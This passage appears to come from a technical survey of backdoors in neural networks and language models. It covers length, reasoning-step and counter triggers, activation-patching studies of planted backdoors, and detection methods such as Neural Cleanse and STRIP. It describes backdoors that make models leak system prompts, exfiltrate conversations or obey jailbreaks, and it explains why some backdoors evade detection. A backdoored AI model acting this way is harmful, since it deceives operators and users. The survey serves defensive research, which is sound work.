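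In the first tests, four models sorted news stories by topic. For all three kinds of length condition, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 gave the attacker's label to every input that met the condition. Gemma-3-4B did so for 96.88% of inputs with an exact length and 99.49% with a minimum length. A clean model scores 25% on the same measure because some of the stories belong to the target category. The CIFAR-10 figures include the same effect, but here the paper reports the baseline.

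With the exact-length trigger, clean accuracy on Gemma-3-4B fell only slightly, from 91.68% to 91.01%, but Wen and colleagues measured it only on inputs that did not meet the length condition. In one of their models, the backdoor activated at 90 tokens, or roughly 70 English words. Nearly every longer story would get the attacker's label, so a user whose test set included long stories would almost certainly notice. The accidental triggering rate is roughly the share of ordinary inputs that are long enough to activate the backdoor.

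To find out which aspect of length mattered, Wen and colleagues gave this model texts of 30 to 60 tokens and changed the position numbers but not the words. With normal numbering, the model chose the target label 24.2% of the time, and adding 40 or 80 to every position did not change this. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%. Doubling stretches these texts to roughly 60 to 120 positions, so only some pass 90, while tripling takes nearly all of them past it. Adding 50 filler tokens that attention ignored made no difference. The model was therefore responding to the distances between the tokens it attended to, not to how much space the text took up.

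Wen and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell long texts from short ones using the model's hidden states. This became harder towards the last layers of a clean model, but the two groups remained perfectly separable in every layer of the backdoored model. This fits the idea that the backdoor carries length information through to the output, although the model may not use the information that the classifier detects.

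The model learns only an approximate threshold. In another test, the backdoor was supposed to make a model reveal its system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) once an input reached 64 tokens. The model revealed the prompt for 15% of inputs at 60 tokens, 55% at 63 and 100% at 67. Neighbouring positions have similar representations inside the model, which makes a sharp cut-off hard to learn.

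A length trigger can also fire without an attacker present, because conversations get longer over time. Wen and colleagues trained a model to try to email out the conversation history once the conversation was long enough. It did this in 1% of conversations below 500 tokens, 37% of those between 500 and 700, and 78% of longer ones (25 of 32). They treat the result as a proof of concept, since real harm would depend on whether the surrounding software carried out the request.

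MetaBackdoor uses an unusual input trigger, the length of the text. The attacker chose this length and did not set a value for any hidden neuron. Only the text of the conversation carries over from earlier steps, so someone who saw all of it could count its tokens and predict fairly well whether the backdoor would fire. A filter that examines only the latest message or looks only for suspicious words would miss the trigger.

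### Triggers in the model's own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and each step becomes part of the input for the next. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger in these steps, so the user's question need not contain it. In one version, the trigger is an arithmetic operator. When the model's reasoning uses that operator, the model replaces it with another and carries the error through to its answer.

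The attacker is a developer who publishes a customised version of someone else's model and hides the rule in the customising instructions, without changing the weights. Guo and colleagues tested five models on eight sets of reasoning problems. On school mathematics questions, the operator version altered the result as intended in 100% of triggered cases with OpenAI's o1 and 72.0% with Llama 3. Llama 3's accuracy on these questions fell from 65.3% without the backdoor to 49.2% with it, although Guo and colleagues describe the attack's effect on accuracy as negligible.

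The trigger is in text that the model has just written. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce reasoning that contains the trigger and sets off the backdoor on one attempt but not on the next. In designing an attack, Guo and colleagues wanted the example questions shown to new users to look harmless, so they had to generate several lines of reasoning for each candidate to find questions that rarely set off the backdoor.

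They write that the trigger does not rely on features of the input. It does not rely on fixed words in the question, but it can depend on the kind of problem, since a problem about adding up prices will nearly always lead to a step with a plus sign. The trigger is readable text rather than an internal condition on neurons, even if a provider hides that text from users. Removing the developer's instructions removes the backdoor.

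### Counting towards activation

A backdoor can also stay inactive until its trigger has appeared many times. Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, attached a small piece of code to BERT, a language model they used to classify text. The code counts the inputs that contain a chosen combination of words. Until the count reaches a threshold, the code reduces the model's attention to those words, so the model answers normally. After that, it adds a large number to the target label's score whenever the combination appears.

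With a threshold of 500, the backdoor almost never fired on the first 400 triggered inputs and fired occasionally on the next 100. Once active, it produced the target label for 98.7% to 100% of triggered inputs on four datasets. Clean accuracy was above 94%, as stated in the abstract, on only two of the four datasets. On the other two it was 91.9% and 84.6%, each within a percentage point of a clean model's accuracy.

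The published formula for the threshold does not produce 500. It is

$$O^* = \left\lceil (a/c)^{1/b} - 1 \right\rceil$$

where $O^*$ is the required count, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are settings, and the brackets mean rounding up. The paper prints two different values for $a$. With $b = 2$ and $c = 500$, one gives a threshold of 0 and the other gives 22. The measured curves do change at around 500, so the experiments probably used settings other than those in print.

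Ding and colleagues argue that a delay would let an attacker use everyday words as triggers, since without one, a backdoor on a common word would immediately ruin the model's accuracy. Their experiments used only rare strings such as "cf", so this remains untested. A common word would also ruin accuracy once the delay ended, though that might be acceptable to an attacker who needs the backdoor for only a day.

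The count resets when the operator reloads the model, so a service that restarts often might never reach the threshold. If an operator spreads queries evenly over ten separate copies, each copy needs 500 triggered inputs, or about 5,000 in total. The design resembles a sequential hardware trojan, which also relies on a counter. The count is stored in code added to the program that runs the model, not in a neuron's activation. The backdoor activates only if the count has reached the threshold and the current input contains a triggering phrase.

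*Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) puts the counter outside the model. A controller in the surrounding software counts how many of eight ordinary terms have appeared in a user's requests. When a request contains a counted term, the controller adds one of four hidden tokens to the model's input. The attacker has trained the model to respond differently to each token. The first leaves its reasoning intact, the second makes it skip a necessary step, the third makes it reason wrongly but still answer correctly, and the fourth makes both the reasoning and the answer wrong.

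Imu and colleagues tested three models on three sets of reasoning problems. In all 36 combinations of model, dataset and stage, the intended behaviour was the most common one. Averaged over the models, it occurred in 75.6% to 99.5% of responses. The researchers judged the responses by hand. The percentages suggest that many settings had only about 30 responses, so differences of a few points mean little.

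For the model, each hidden token is an ordinary input trigger. It is hidden only from the user, who sees the request before the controller changes it. A defender who logged the exact tokens reaching the model would see the extra one. If the defender ran the same weights without the controller, the model would never receive the hidden tokens and would probably answer normally, however many of the eight terms the user typed.

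## Internal switches in language models

Most attackers who plant a backdoor in a language model choose a phrase as its trigger. The phrase changes the model's answer by changing its activations. Researchers have traced these activation changes in several models, and in some they could switch the backdoor behaviour on without the phrase by editing the activations directly.

### Hidden states and attention heads

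A transformer stores a list of numbers, its hidden state, for every token in the text. Each layer adds to this list:

$$h_i = h_{i-1} + a_i + m_i$$

where $h_i$ is a token's hidden state after layer $i$, $a_i$ is the output of the layer's attention step, and $m_i$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token separately. Because layers add their results instead of overwriting earlier ones, information from layer 5 can still be present in layer 30.

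Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head gives the current token and each earlier token a relevance score $s$, converts the scores into weights proportional to $e^s$ that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Attention heads cannot use later tokens, so only the last token's hidden state can contain information from the whole text. After the final layer, the model uses that hidden state to score every possible next token. A trigger phrase can therefore change the next token only by changing the last token's hidden state.

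### Activation patching

Activation patching means copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what they cause.

A researcher runs the model on a prompt that contains the trigger and saves the activations. They then damage the trigger, for example by replacing its tokens with noise, and run the model again to get a normal answer. Finally, they repeat the damaged run but overwrite the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its saved value. If the attacker's answer returns, that component carries information the backdoor uses.

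For a backdoor that switches a model from English to French, the researcher can measure $D$, the average score of some common French tokens minus that of some common English ones. The effect of a patch is then

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{damaged}}}{D_{\text{triggered}} - D_{\text{damaged}}} \times 100\%$$

If $D$ is 5.5 with the trigger, −0.9 with the damaged trigger and 2.3 after the patch, the recovery is 3.2/6.4, or 50%. The reverse experiment copies a value from the damaged run into the triggered run to see whether the backdoor fails without the original value.

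### How a Latin phrase leads to French text

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models. Its developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, the initial training on a large body of text. One three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French, and another switches it to German. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traced the French backdoor through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model, mostly using 100 prompts.

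They found that attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information about the phrase into the last token's hidden state. No single head detects the phrase, since none they tested accounted for more than about 3% of the recovery, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

The phrase worked on 98.9% of prompts. Four of the five other word orders still worked on at least 96%, and complete reversal worked on 69.8%, so the trigger set is larger than the one phrase that the developers planted. Shuffling the phrase's nine tokens across word boundaries left only 12% of prompts favouring French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads build a representation of each word and then add these together, which would give the same sum in any order. This does not explain why reversal does worse, but they suggest that it may put the words in the wrong positions for later heads.

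The signal becomes hard to recognise in the middle layers. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a hidden state, on 30 pairs of French and English sentences. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but they classified triggered text as English through most of the middle and late layers and as French only at the end. Overwriting the last token's hidden state at any of these layers with one from a damaged run stopped the switch to French, so the signal was still present in all of them.

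Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction that separates French from English, but the evidence for this is weaker. They estimated the direction by averaging the differences between paired sentences, and between layers 16 and 29 those differences varied too much from pair to pair to give a stable direction for comparison. They acknowledge this and rely mainly on the patching results. A safer conclusion is that probes trained on ordinary French miss the signal.

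The last layer's MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens, and patching this MLP alone gave 62% recovery. The attention step in layer 17 gave another 22%, but this varied widely between prompts.

The whole process runs through the last token. This is expected at the final layer, where the model computes the next word from that token's hidden state alone. The result is more informative for the middle layers, because later attention heads could have read the phrase again from earlier tokens but did not restore the switch.

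The method of damaging the trigger also affected some results. Random noise produced gibberish in 6 of 10 sample outputs, so Kulumba and colleagues repeated the main tests by replacing the trigger phrase with common English words. Most figures changed by no more than about 3 percentage points. But at layer 3, restoring the last token's hidden state gave 1% recovery with noise and 47% with common words, so it is unclear how much of the signal is already in place by that layer.

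### Heads that also handle ordinary French

A backdoor could use its own attention heads or the ones the model already uses to choose a language. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested which it does in Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

To find the trigger heads, they patched activations from prompts with the real phrase into prompts with fake Latin phrases of the same length. To find the ordinary language heads, they patched activations from French or German passages into English ones, with no trigger in either. They compared the ten strongest heads from each test using the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share five heads, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

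The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which corresponds to three to six shared heads out of ten. Random lists would give an index below 0.01. In the 8-billion-parameter model, French had five shared heads and German had six.

Both studies found that the model detects the phrase in its early layers. Lasnier and colleagues put this between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model, or roughly layers 2 to 8 of 32. The most prominent shared heads for French are much later, in layers 27 and 30, so they probably help to produce French after earlier layers have detected the phrase.

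Removing the shared heads made it harder for the models to predict German text, with or without the trigger. For French, removing them had no significant effect in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models produce French by default because they trained on so much of it. That may be right, but the result does not confirm that the French backdoor needs the shared heads.

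### A vector that replaces the phrase

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a single vector that could replace a trigger phrase. They planted three backdoors in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, by fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. In the label backdoor, extra sentences around a sports story made the model classify it as world news. In the refusal backdoor, "Current year: 2024" made the model refuse with a fixed sentence. In the jailbreak backdoor, the word "SUDO" made the model comply with harmful requests that it would normally refuse.

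For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over many triggered prompts. They then inserted these averages into runs on clean prompts, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the attacker's answer became. The backdoor vector $V$ is the sum of the averages for the 32 heads with the largest effects, about 3% of the total:

$$V = \sum_{j \in \text{top } 32} \bar{a}_j$$

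They added $V$ to the last token's hidden state at one layer to switch the backdoor on, or subtracted it to switch the backdoor off. The table gives attack success rates. Without the phrase or the vector, every rate was 0%.

| Model and backdoor | No phrase, $V$ added | Phrase only | Phrase, $V$ subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, label | 48.4% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Llama, refusal | 66.0% | 100% | 4.7% |
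| Llama, jailbreak | 85.2% | 75.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen, label | 100% | 91.9% | 0% |
| Qwen, refusal | 48.1% | 100% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 26.6% | 78.9% | 55.9% |

Vectors made from 32 randomly chosen heads activated the backdoors on at most 6.7% of clean prompts, so the effect of $V$ depends on which heads it is made from. But the abstract's claim that $V$ raises success to about 100% holds for only one of the six cases. Yu and colleagues also chose the best layer for each result, which makes the vector look more effective than it would at a layer fixed in advance.

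The jailbreak figures are harder to interpret because any answer without a standard refusal phrase counted as a success. If adding $V$ made the model produce nonsense, that would count too.

It is also unclear whether $V$ represents the trigger or just the answer. Steering, which means adding a vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour, can make even a model without a backdoor refuse more requests. $V$ might therefore push the model towards refusing, complying or answering "world news" without representing the trigger. The refusal backdoor provides some evidence against this, because only the exact planted sentence counted as a success. Comparing $V$ with random heads does not answer the question. A better test would be to add $V$ to the original models, which have no planted backdoor.

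#### What subtraction leaves behind

Subtracting $V$ is less effective than the table suggests. *Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, an independent reproduction on LessWrong, found similar attack success rates for the refusal backdoor. But when $V$ was subtracted at layer 20 of Llama, 69.5% of the answers were "Sorry. I can not help with that." The original measure counted these refusals as cured because they did not match the planted sentence.

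The author then used another language model to judge whether the answers were good. At the best layers, subtraction restored good answers to 46% of their normal frequency on Llama and 28% on Qwen. Measured by attack success rate, it had appeared to remove 95% and 75% of the backdoor's effect. On Llama, subtraction at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as subtraction at layer 20, the best layer by the original measure.

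The reproduction did not retest adding the vector to clean prompts. The original results from adding it still show that an internal change can be enough to produce the attacker's output. The subtraction results are weaker evidence that the backdoor depends on $V$, because the model often kept refusing in different words.

#### Who chose the internal state

Yu and colleagues chose the phrases, and training determined which heads responded to them. These backdoors therefore have input triggers, even though someone with access to the activations can activate them without the phrase. An unrelated prompt might also activate them by producing a similar hidden state. The LessWrong author mentions that the backdoored model also responded to text related in meaning to the trigger, but gives no figures.

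An attacker can choose the internal state. *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes writing a chosen activation direction into a model's weights, though an input trigger still activates it.

### How many components the switch uses

Yu and colleagues also silenced the 32 strongest heads to see whether the backdoors needed them. According to the abstract, this cuts attack success by over 90%, but that was true in only two of the six cases. Success fell from 100% to 9.7% for Llama's label backdoor and from 75.8% to 3.5% for its jailbreak backdoor. Qwen's refusal backdoor still worked 90.6% of the time. Silencing just the strongest head in Qwen never reduced success by more than 4 percentage points.

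*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found much more concentrated effects in the same Qwen model, where disrupting a single head in certain layers cut attack success by 38–60%. Its method differed in that it made the head weight all tokens equally instead of setting its output to zero. The backdoors in that model also shared pathways, which may have made individual heads more important.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of components that could carry a backdoor and found one containing 0.42% of the components they considered. Removing it cut attack success from 100% to 0.4% and preserved over 99% of general performance. They conclude that backdoor components are separate from those behind general abilities, whereas Lasnier and colleagues found that the two overlap substantially in Gaperon.

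Both results may be correct. The *SafeSeek* backdoor came from fine-tuning a finished model, while Gaperon learned its backdoors alongside French and German. The *SafeSeek* search also penalised overlap between the backdoor components and the rest of the model, so it favoured sets of components that looked separate. A set that can be removed cleanly is useful to a defender, but the model may have other sets that work just as well and overlap more.

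In some models, a backdoor may depend on more than a single hidden state. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (2026) examines a backdoor in a model that reasons through a series of vectors instead of written words. When the researchers decoded each vector separately, every one pointed to the correct answer, yet the model's final answer was always wrong. They conclude that the backdoor depends on how the vectors relate to one another. However, a simple classifier could detect the trigger from the first vector alone.

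### Whether the switch has a threshold

Yu and colleagues compare the backdoor mechanism to a switch they can control by adding or subtracting $V$. They varied the layer but always used $V$ at full strength, so their results cannot show whether the response jumps at some point or rises gradually as the strength increases. Testing this would require adding $\alpha V$ for many values of the strength $\alpha$.

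Even then, a sudden change in the answer would not prove that the model contains a threshold. Suppose the model is choosing between an English and a French word, and the French word's lead is

$$D = -2 + 8\alpha$$

This is a straight line, so nothing inside the model changes abruptly. But if the model always picks the higher-scoring word, its answer switches from English to French at $\alpha = 0.25$. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, the chance of French is $1/(1 + e^{-D})$, which rises smoothly from 12% at $\alpha = 0$ to 50% at 0.25 and 88% at 0.5.

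Averaging over prompts can hide a jump in the same way. If a model switches abruptly on each prompt, but at a different strength for each, the share of prompts on which it has switched will rise gradually with strength. The success rates in the table may reflect this. At full strength, adding $V$ activated Llama's refusal backdoor on 66% of clean prompts, so the same addition was too little, or perhaps too much, for the others.

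Research on ordinary steering has begun to measure such curves. According to *CBMAS* (2026), nobody had systematically studied steering as a continuous process across strength and depth. *Genesis Steering* (2026) describes a protocol that records the lowest strength at which each prompt's answer changes and the average rate at each strength. The protocol also tracks how many responses become incoherent or go off topic, since a strong enough vector can stop a model from producing sensible text.

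This damage can make the response fall again. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), steering two small Qwen models towards refusal made them refuse more unsafe requests up to a strength of about 0.3–0.5, but at higher strengths the refusal rate fell to nearly zero. A simple condition of the form $g \ge \theta$ would stay met as the strength increased. These models had no planted backdoor, but scaling up a backdoor vector could cause the same damage.

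MetaBackdoor provides a partial comparison. Its success rate rose over several tokens instead of jumping at the chosen length, but the researchers varied the input, not the strength of an internal signal. In Gaperon, recovery follows an S-shaped curve across layers. That curve shows where the model assembles the phrase, and would look the same whether or not a later layer applied a threshold to the result.

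*LLM Forensics* (2026) describes a test that could help show whether backdoors that switch languages have an internal threshold. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into simpler features. The researchers add one feature to prompts without the trigger, at an adjustable strength, and measure how often the model switches language. Repeating this at many strengths and recording the token scores for each prompt would distinguish a jump inside the model from one that appears only when it picks a word. If the scores stayed almost flat and then rose sharply at a similar strength on most prompts, that would be good evidence of an internal threshold.

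## Why inspecting inputs alone is not enough

Researchers who can read a language model's activations can follow a backdoor's signal from layer to layer. Many defenders can inspect only the inputs, for example with a filter that checks each image or prompt before it reaches the model. They cannot rely on such a filter to stop an internal trigger, although the argument for this is narrower than it first seems.

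### The argument against input filters

The argument has three premises:

1. The builder set the condition on activations. The backdoor fires when $g(h(x)) \ge \theta$, where $h$ stands for all the layers before the condition.
2. Many different inputs can produce activations that meet the condition, and someone who has only the inputs does not know $h$.
3. The inputs that meet the condition need not share any visible feature, just as 0011 and 1100 both fire the four-bit sum trigger.

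It follows that a filter on inputs alone cannot reliably separate the trigger set from ordinary data.

Most of the difficulty comes from not knowing $h$. Many pictures have an average brightness above 200, and a filter can identify them all by computing the average. It cannot do the same for an internal trigger, because it lacks the layers that compute the condition. Suppose a picture of a dog triggers a backdoor in one model but not in another trained separately for the same task. A filter that receives only the picture must return the same result for both models, so it is wrong about one of them.

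Inspecting inputs might not be enough even if the builder discloses the trigger. A filter can look for a yellow sticker in an input, but it generally can't tell whether the input will make a hidden neuron's activation reach 8 without running the network up to that neuron.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple backdoor whose odds of firing can be calculated. The builder divides the numbers in an input into $n$ groups and picks a secret string of $n$ bits. In each group, the backdoor counts the numbers that are zero or above and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. It fires if these bits match the secret string. For the groups (3, −1, 2) and (−4, −2, 5), the counts are 2 and 1, so the bits are 01. Changing the sign of any one number would flip one bit.

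A randomly chosen secret string matches any given input with probability $2^{-n}$, so every input is equally likely to be in the trigger set, whatever it looks like. A filter that blocks 1% of ordinary inputs would on average catch 1% of the ordinary inputs that trigger the backdoor, which is no better than blocking inputs at random. The attacker can also make any input trigger the backdoor by changing at most one sign per group. A filter might do better against these altered inputs if the changes look unnatural.

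A filter can also look for a patch if the attacker always uses the same one. But according to *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, even ordinary patch triggers are hard to find by scanning images, because a patch can have any shape and may be only a few pixels in a corner.

### When the same input appears on both sides

Filtering inputs is harder if the backdoor's condition also depends on $s$, the part of the network's state that the current input does not determine. At a rate of 0.1%, the dropout backdoor fires on about one query in 1,000, whatever the picture. Over 1,000 queries with the same picture, a filter that always blocks it is wrong about 999 times, and one that always allows it is wrong about once. Inspecting the picture more closely cannot help, because it is identical whether or not the backdoor fires.

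A filter that keeps a full record of earlier inputs could still find the earlier patch that set an agent's stored state, but the record does not help when the trigger depends on a random number or a temperature sensor on the chip.

### Trying inputs until one fires

Anyone who can run the model can submit inputs and look at the answers. If a share $p$ of ordinary inputs fires the backdoor, the probability that at least one of $q$ independent tests fires it is $1 - (1 - p)^q$. Setting this to 95% gives

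$$q = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

A backdoor that fires on one ordinary input in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests to find, which is not much computing. In *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a traffic-sign network classified ten small pictures in about 6 milliseconds. The last column below assumes that speed.

| Accidental triggering rate | Tests for a 95% chance | Time |
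|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 18 seconds |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 30 minutes |
| $2^{-32}$ (1 in 4.3 billion) | 13 billion | 3 months |
| $2^{-64}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{19}$ | 1 billion years |

With the checksum backdoor, an attacker can move from the third row to the fourth just by lengthening the secret string from 32 bits to 64. This adds very little work for the attacker, who knows the string.

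The tester also needs millions of suitable inputs, which may not exist for a specialised task such as reading scans of a rare disease. Even with enough inputs, the tester may not recognise the backdoor. A model with 99% accuracy makes about 30,000 ordinary mistakes in 3 million tests, and a backdoor that activates on one input in a million adds about three more. A tester who has a clean copy of the same model can run both and investigate every difference. Without a clean copy, the tester needs a correct label for every input and some way to tell the three backdoor errors from the other 30,000.

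Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) write in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on held-out samples cannot reveal a backdoor, because it stays dormant without its trigger. This is true when the trigger is a patch that never appears in ordinary pictures, but an internal trigger can fire on ordinary pictures by accident, so a large enough test may expose it. The dropout backdoor, which no input filter can stop, is one of the easiest to find by testing. If it fires on 0.1% of queries, about 3,000 queries with any picture are enough to find it.

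### Searching for the trigger with Neural Cleanse

A tester can also use trigger inversion, which means searching for a trigger instead of waiting for one to appear. Neural Cleanse, a well-known method for image classifiers, treats each label as a possible target and looks for the smallest patch that makes the network give that label to nearly every image.

The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$. For each pixel, the mask holds a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the pattern replaces the original image $x$:

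$$x' = (1 - m)\,x + m\,\Delta$$

A mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone, and a value of 1 replaces it completely. Gradient descent then changes $m$ and $\Delta$ over a set of clean images to minimise

$$\ell(y_t, f(x')) + \lambda |m|$$

Here $f$ is the network, $\ell$ measures how far its output is from the label $y_t$, and $|m|$ is the sum of the mask values. $\lambda$ controls how strongly the search favours small patches. Wang and colleagues vary $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still works on more than 99% of the images.

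A large enough patch can push any classifier towards any label, but a backdoor provides a shortcut to its target. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the patch sizes needed for each label and looks for an unusually small one. Suppose seven labels need patches of size 20, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives a unit of about 29.7. The smallest patch is 80 below the median, or 2.7 units. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose patch size is more than 2 units below the median, so it flags the label with the size-20 patch.

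Wang and colleagues tested the method on four networks with *BadNets* backdoors and two from *Trojaning Attack*. It flagged the correct label in all six and did not flag any of the clean versions. It also wrongly flagged 23 other labels on a network that recognises 1,283 people, and one other label on a *Trojaning Attack* network. The full search on the 1,283-person network took 5.2 hours, and a version that drops unpromising labels early took 1.3 hours.

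The two Trojaning Attack networks are the most relevant to internal triggers, because the attacker designed each patch around a neuron. On these networks, the search found patches in different places from the originals, about 11 times smaller on one network and 6 times smaller on the other. These patches still produced the attacker's label more than 97.5% of the time. A large trigger set can therefore help the defender, who needs to find only one pattern that works, not necessarily the one the attacker uses.

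#### What the search assumes

Neural Cleanse assumes that one small pattern activates the backdoor on almost every image. PoTrojan's tests used triggers that fired on one recorded picture, and nothing suggests that a common pattern would activate them. A sum trigger like the four-bit one also has no common pattern, because the change needed to activate it depends on the input.

Gradient descent also needs a slope to follow. If a ReLU neuron is far below its threshold, small changes to the patch leave its output at 0, so the search has no signal that it is getting closer. A pulse function is worse, since it is flat everywhere except at one value. The search might still meet the condition by luck or find a different weakness, but it has no gradient to follow towards the planted one. This makes Cao and colleagues' claim to have proved that Neural Cleanse misses DFBA less surprising.

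The method also misses some ordinary patch triggers. On traffic signs, it stopped detecting patches larger than about a fifth of the picture, because the smallest trigger that produced the target label was no longer unusually small. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had their own backdoors. If a trigger works only on images of certain classes, the defender has to search each pair of source and target labels separately. Wang and colleagues did this successfully for one pair of handwritten digits, but the number of searches grows with the square of the number of labels.

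Neural Cleanse is consistent with the argument against input filters because it uses gradients computed from the network's weights. Someone with only query access would have to estimate those gradients from many queries. Wang and colleagues also used their results to build a filter for incoming images. The filter checks activations, which matched between the original and recovered triggers better than the patches themselves did. When set to block 5% of clean images, it missed fewer than 1.63% of triggered images on the *BadNets* networks, but 4.3% and 28.5% on the two Trojaning Attack networks.

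### Blending inputs with STRIP

STRIP checks each input as it arrives and needs only query access, provided the model returns probabilities. It blends the incoming image with clean images the defender has set aside and submits the blends to the model. A digit classifier usually has low confidence in its prediction for an 8 blended with a 5 or a 3. But if the 8 carries a trigger patch that survives the blending, the classifier still predicts the attacker's label with high confidence.

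The measure of uncertainty is entropy. If $y_{k,i}$ is the probability that the model gives to label $i$ for blend $k$, the average over $N$ blends is

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{k,i}\log_2 y_{k,i}$$

A blend adds 0 to the sum if the model puts all the probability on one label, and 1 if it splits the probability evenly between two. STRIP flags the image if $H$ is below a limit, which the defender sets by measuring $H$ on clean images and choosing how many of them to reject.

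Gao and colleagues describe this as measuring how much the predicted label varies between blends, but the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend. If the model confidently labelled one blend a 3 and the next a 7, $H$ would be 0 and STRIP would flag the image despite the change in label. The method works in their tests because blending two clean pictures usually makes the model unsure.

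STRIP was tested on 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images for each trigger. When set to reject 1% of clean images, it missed no triggered pictures of traffic signs or everyday objects. It missed 1.85% of handwritten digits with a square patch, although the paper states that this setting always keeps misses below 1%. At this setting, a service that handles a million images a day would also block about 10,000 harmless ones.

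STRIP assumes that a trigger works on almost any image and still works when that image is blended with another. Blending changes activations throughout the network, so a condition that requires an exact sum will almost never survive it, and LoneNeuron's pattern of binary digits did not survive blending. The blends then behave like blends of clean images, so STRIP lets the input through. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against triggers that work only on certain classes.

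### Disrupting triggers without recognising them

The triggers that STRIP misses tend to be fragile, so a defender can often break them by slightly altering every input before it reaches the model. JPEG compression, for example, disabled the trigger in most of LoneNeuron's altered pictures.

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more systematic version, in which the defender adds random noise to many copies of an input and averages the model's outputs. If the attacker's change to the input is much smaller than the noise, the averaged output for the altered input is provably close to the one for the original. The defender does not need to detect anything or know how the model works inside.

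The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. More noise covers larger changes but makes the answers less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a change too large for it to cover. The guarantee that accuracy stays high also requires that slightly different inputs rarely have very different correct answers.

### Replaying inputs from the logs

A backdoor that causes visible harm when it activates leaves evidence. If a bank's model approves an absurd loan, the bank can find the application in its logs and resubmit it, and a deterministic model will give the same answer. The bank can then change one field at a time to see which ones matter, without knowing anything about neurons. This is a serious weakness for an attacker who plans to use the same backdoor many times.

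Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that trains a loan classifier for a bank, then sells the bank's customers a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which small details to change, such as the last digits of the requested amount, to guarantee approval. The bank would have a reason to replay these applications through the classifier only if it first noticed the harm, and it might not, because the resulting loans may look ordinary.

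How much an investigator can learn from a logged input depends on the backdoor. One construction by Goldwasser and colleagues adds the same secret numbers to every input the attacker alters. An investigator who has both the original and altered versions of an input can find these numbers by subtraction. In another construction, each altered input contains a code that is valid only for that input. Without the key, seeing more examples does not help anyone make a new one, a property Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. The investigator could block exact repeats, but the attacker's next input would contain a different code.

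A single replay may also fail if the trigger depends on chance, or on earlier inputs that the log does not include.

### Backdoors that no practical test can detect

Goldwasser and colleagues show that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, as long as some standard assumptions in cryptography are true. This limit would also apply to any future test that improves on random inputs, Neural Cleanse or STRIP.

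Their definition starts with an honest training procedure that produces a model $M$. A dishonest trainer runs a different procedure that produces a backdoored model $\tilde{M}$ and a secret key, and the key lets its holder change any input slightly so that the model gives a different answer. Let $A$ be any efficient test that outputs 1 when it judges a model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if

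$$\left|\Pr[A(\tilde{M}) = 1] - \Pr[A(M) = 1]\right|$$

is negligible for every such test. A test that flags 5% of honest models, for example, must also flag almost exactly 5% of backdoored ones. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the key length, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows. A very slow test could still succeed, for instance by trying every key.

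The result depends on whether the tester is black-box or white-box. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), a white-box tester has the training data as well as every weight.

#### A tester who can only send queries

The black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature is a code that someone computes from a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The trainer adds a signature checker alongside the model. The checker treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and it overrides the model's answer if the signature is valid.

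To see any difference from the original model, a tester would have to forge a valid signature. This is infeasible if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nearly all modern cryptography depends on them.

Reading the weights does not help anyone forge a signature, but it may reveal the checker and its public key. A defender could then use the key to recognise every input that carries a valid signature.

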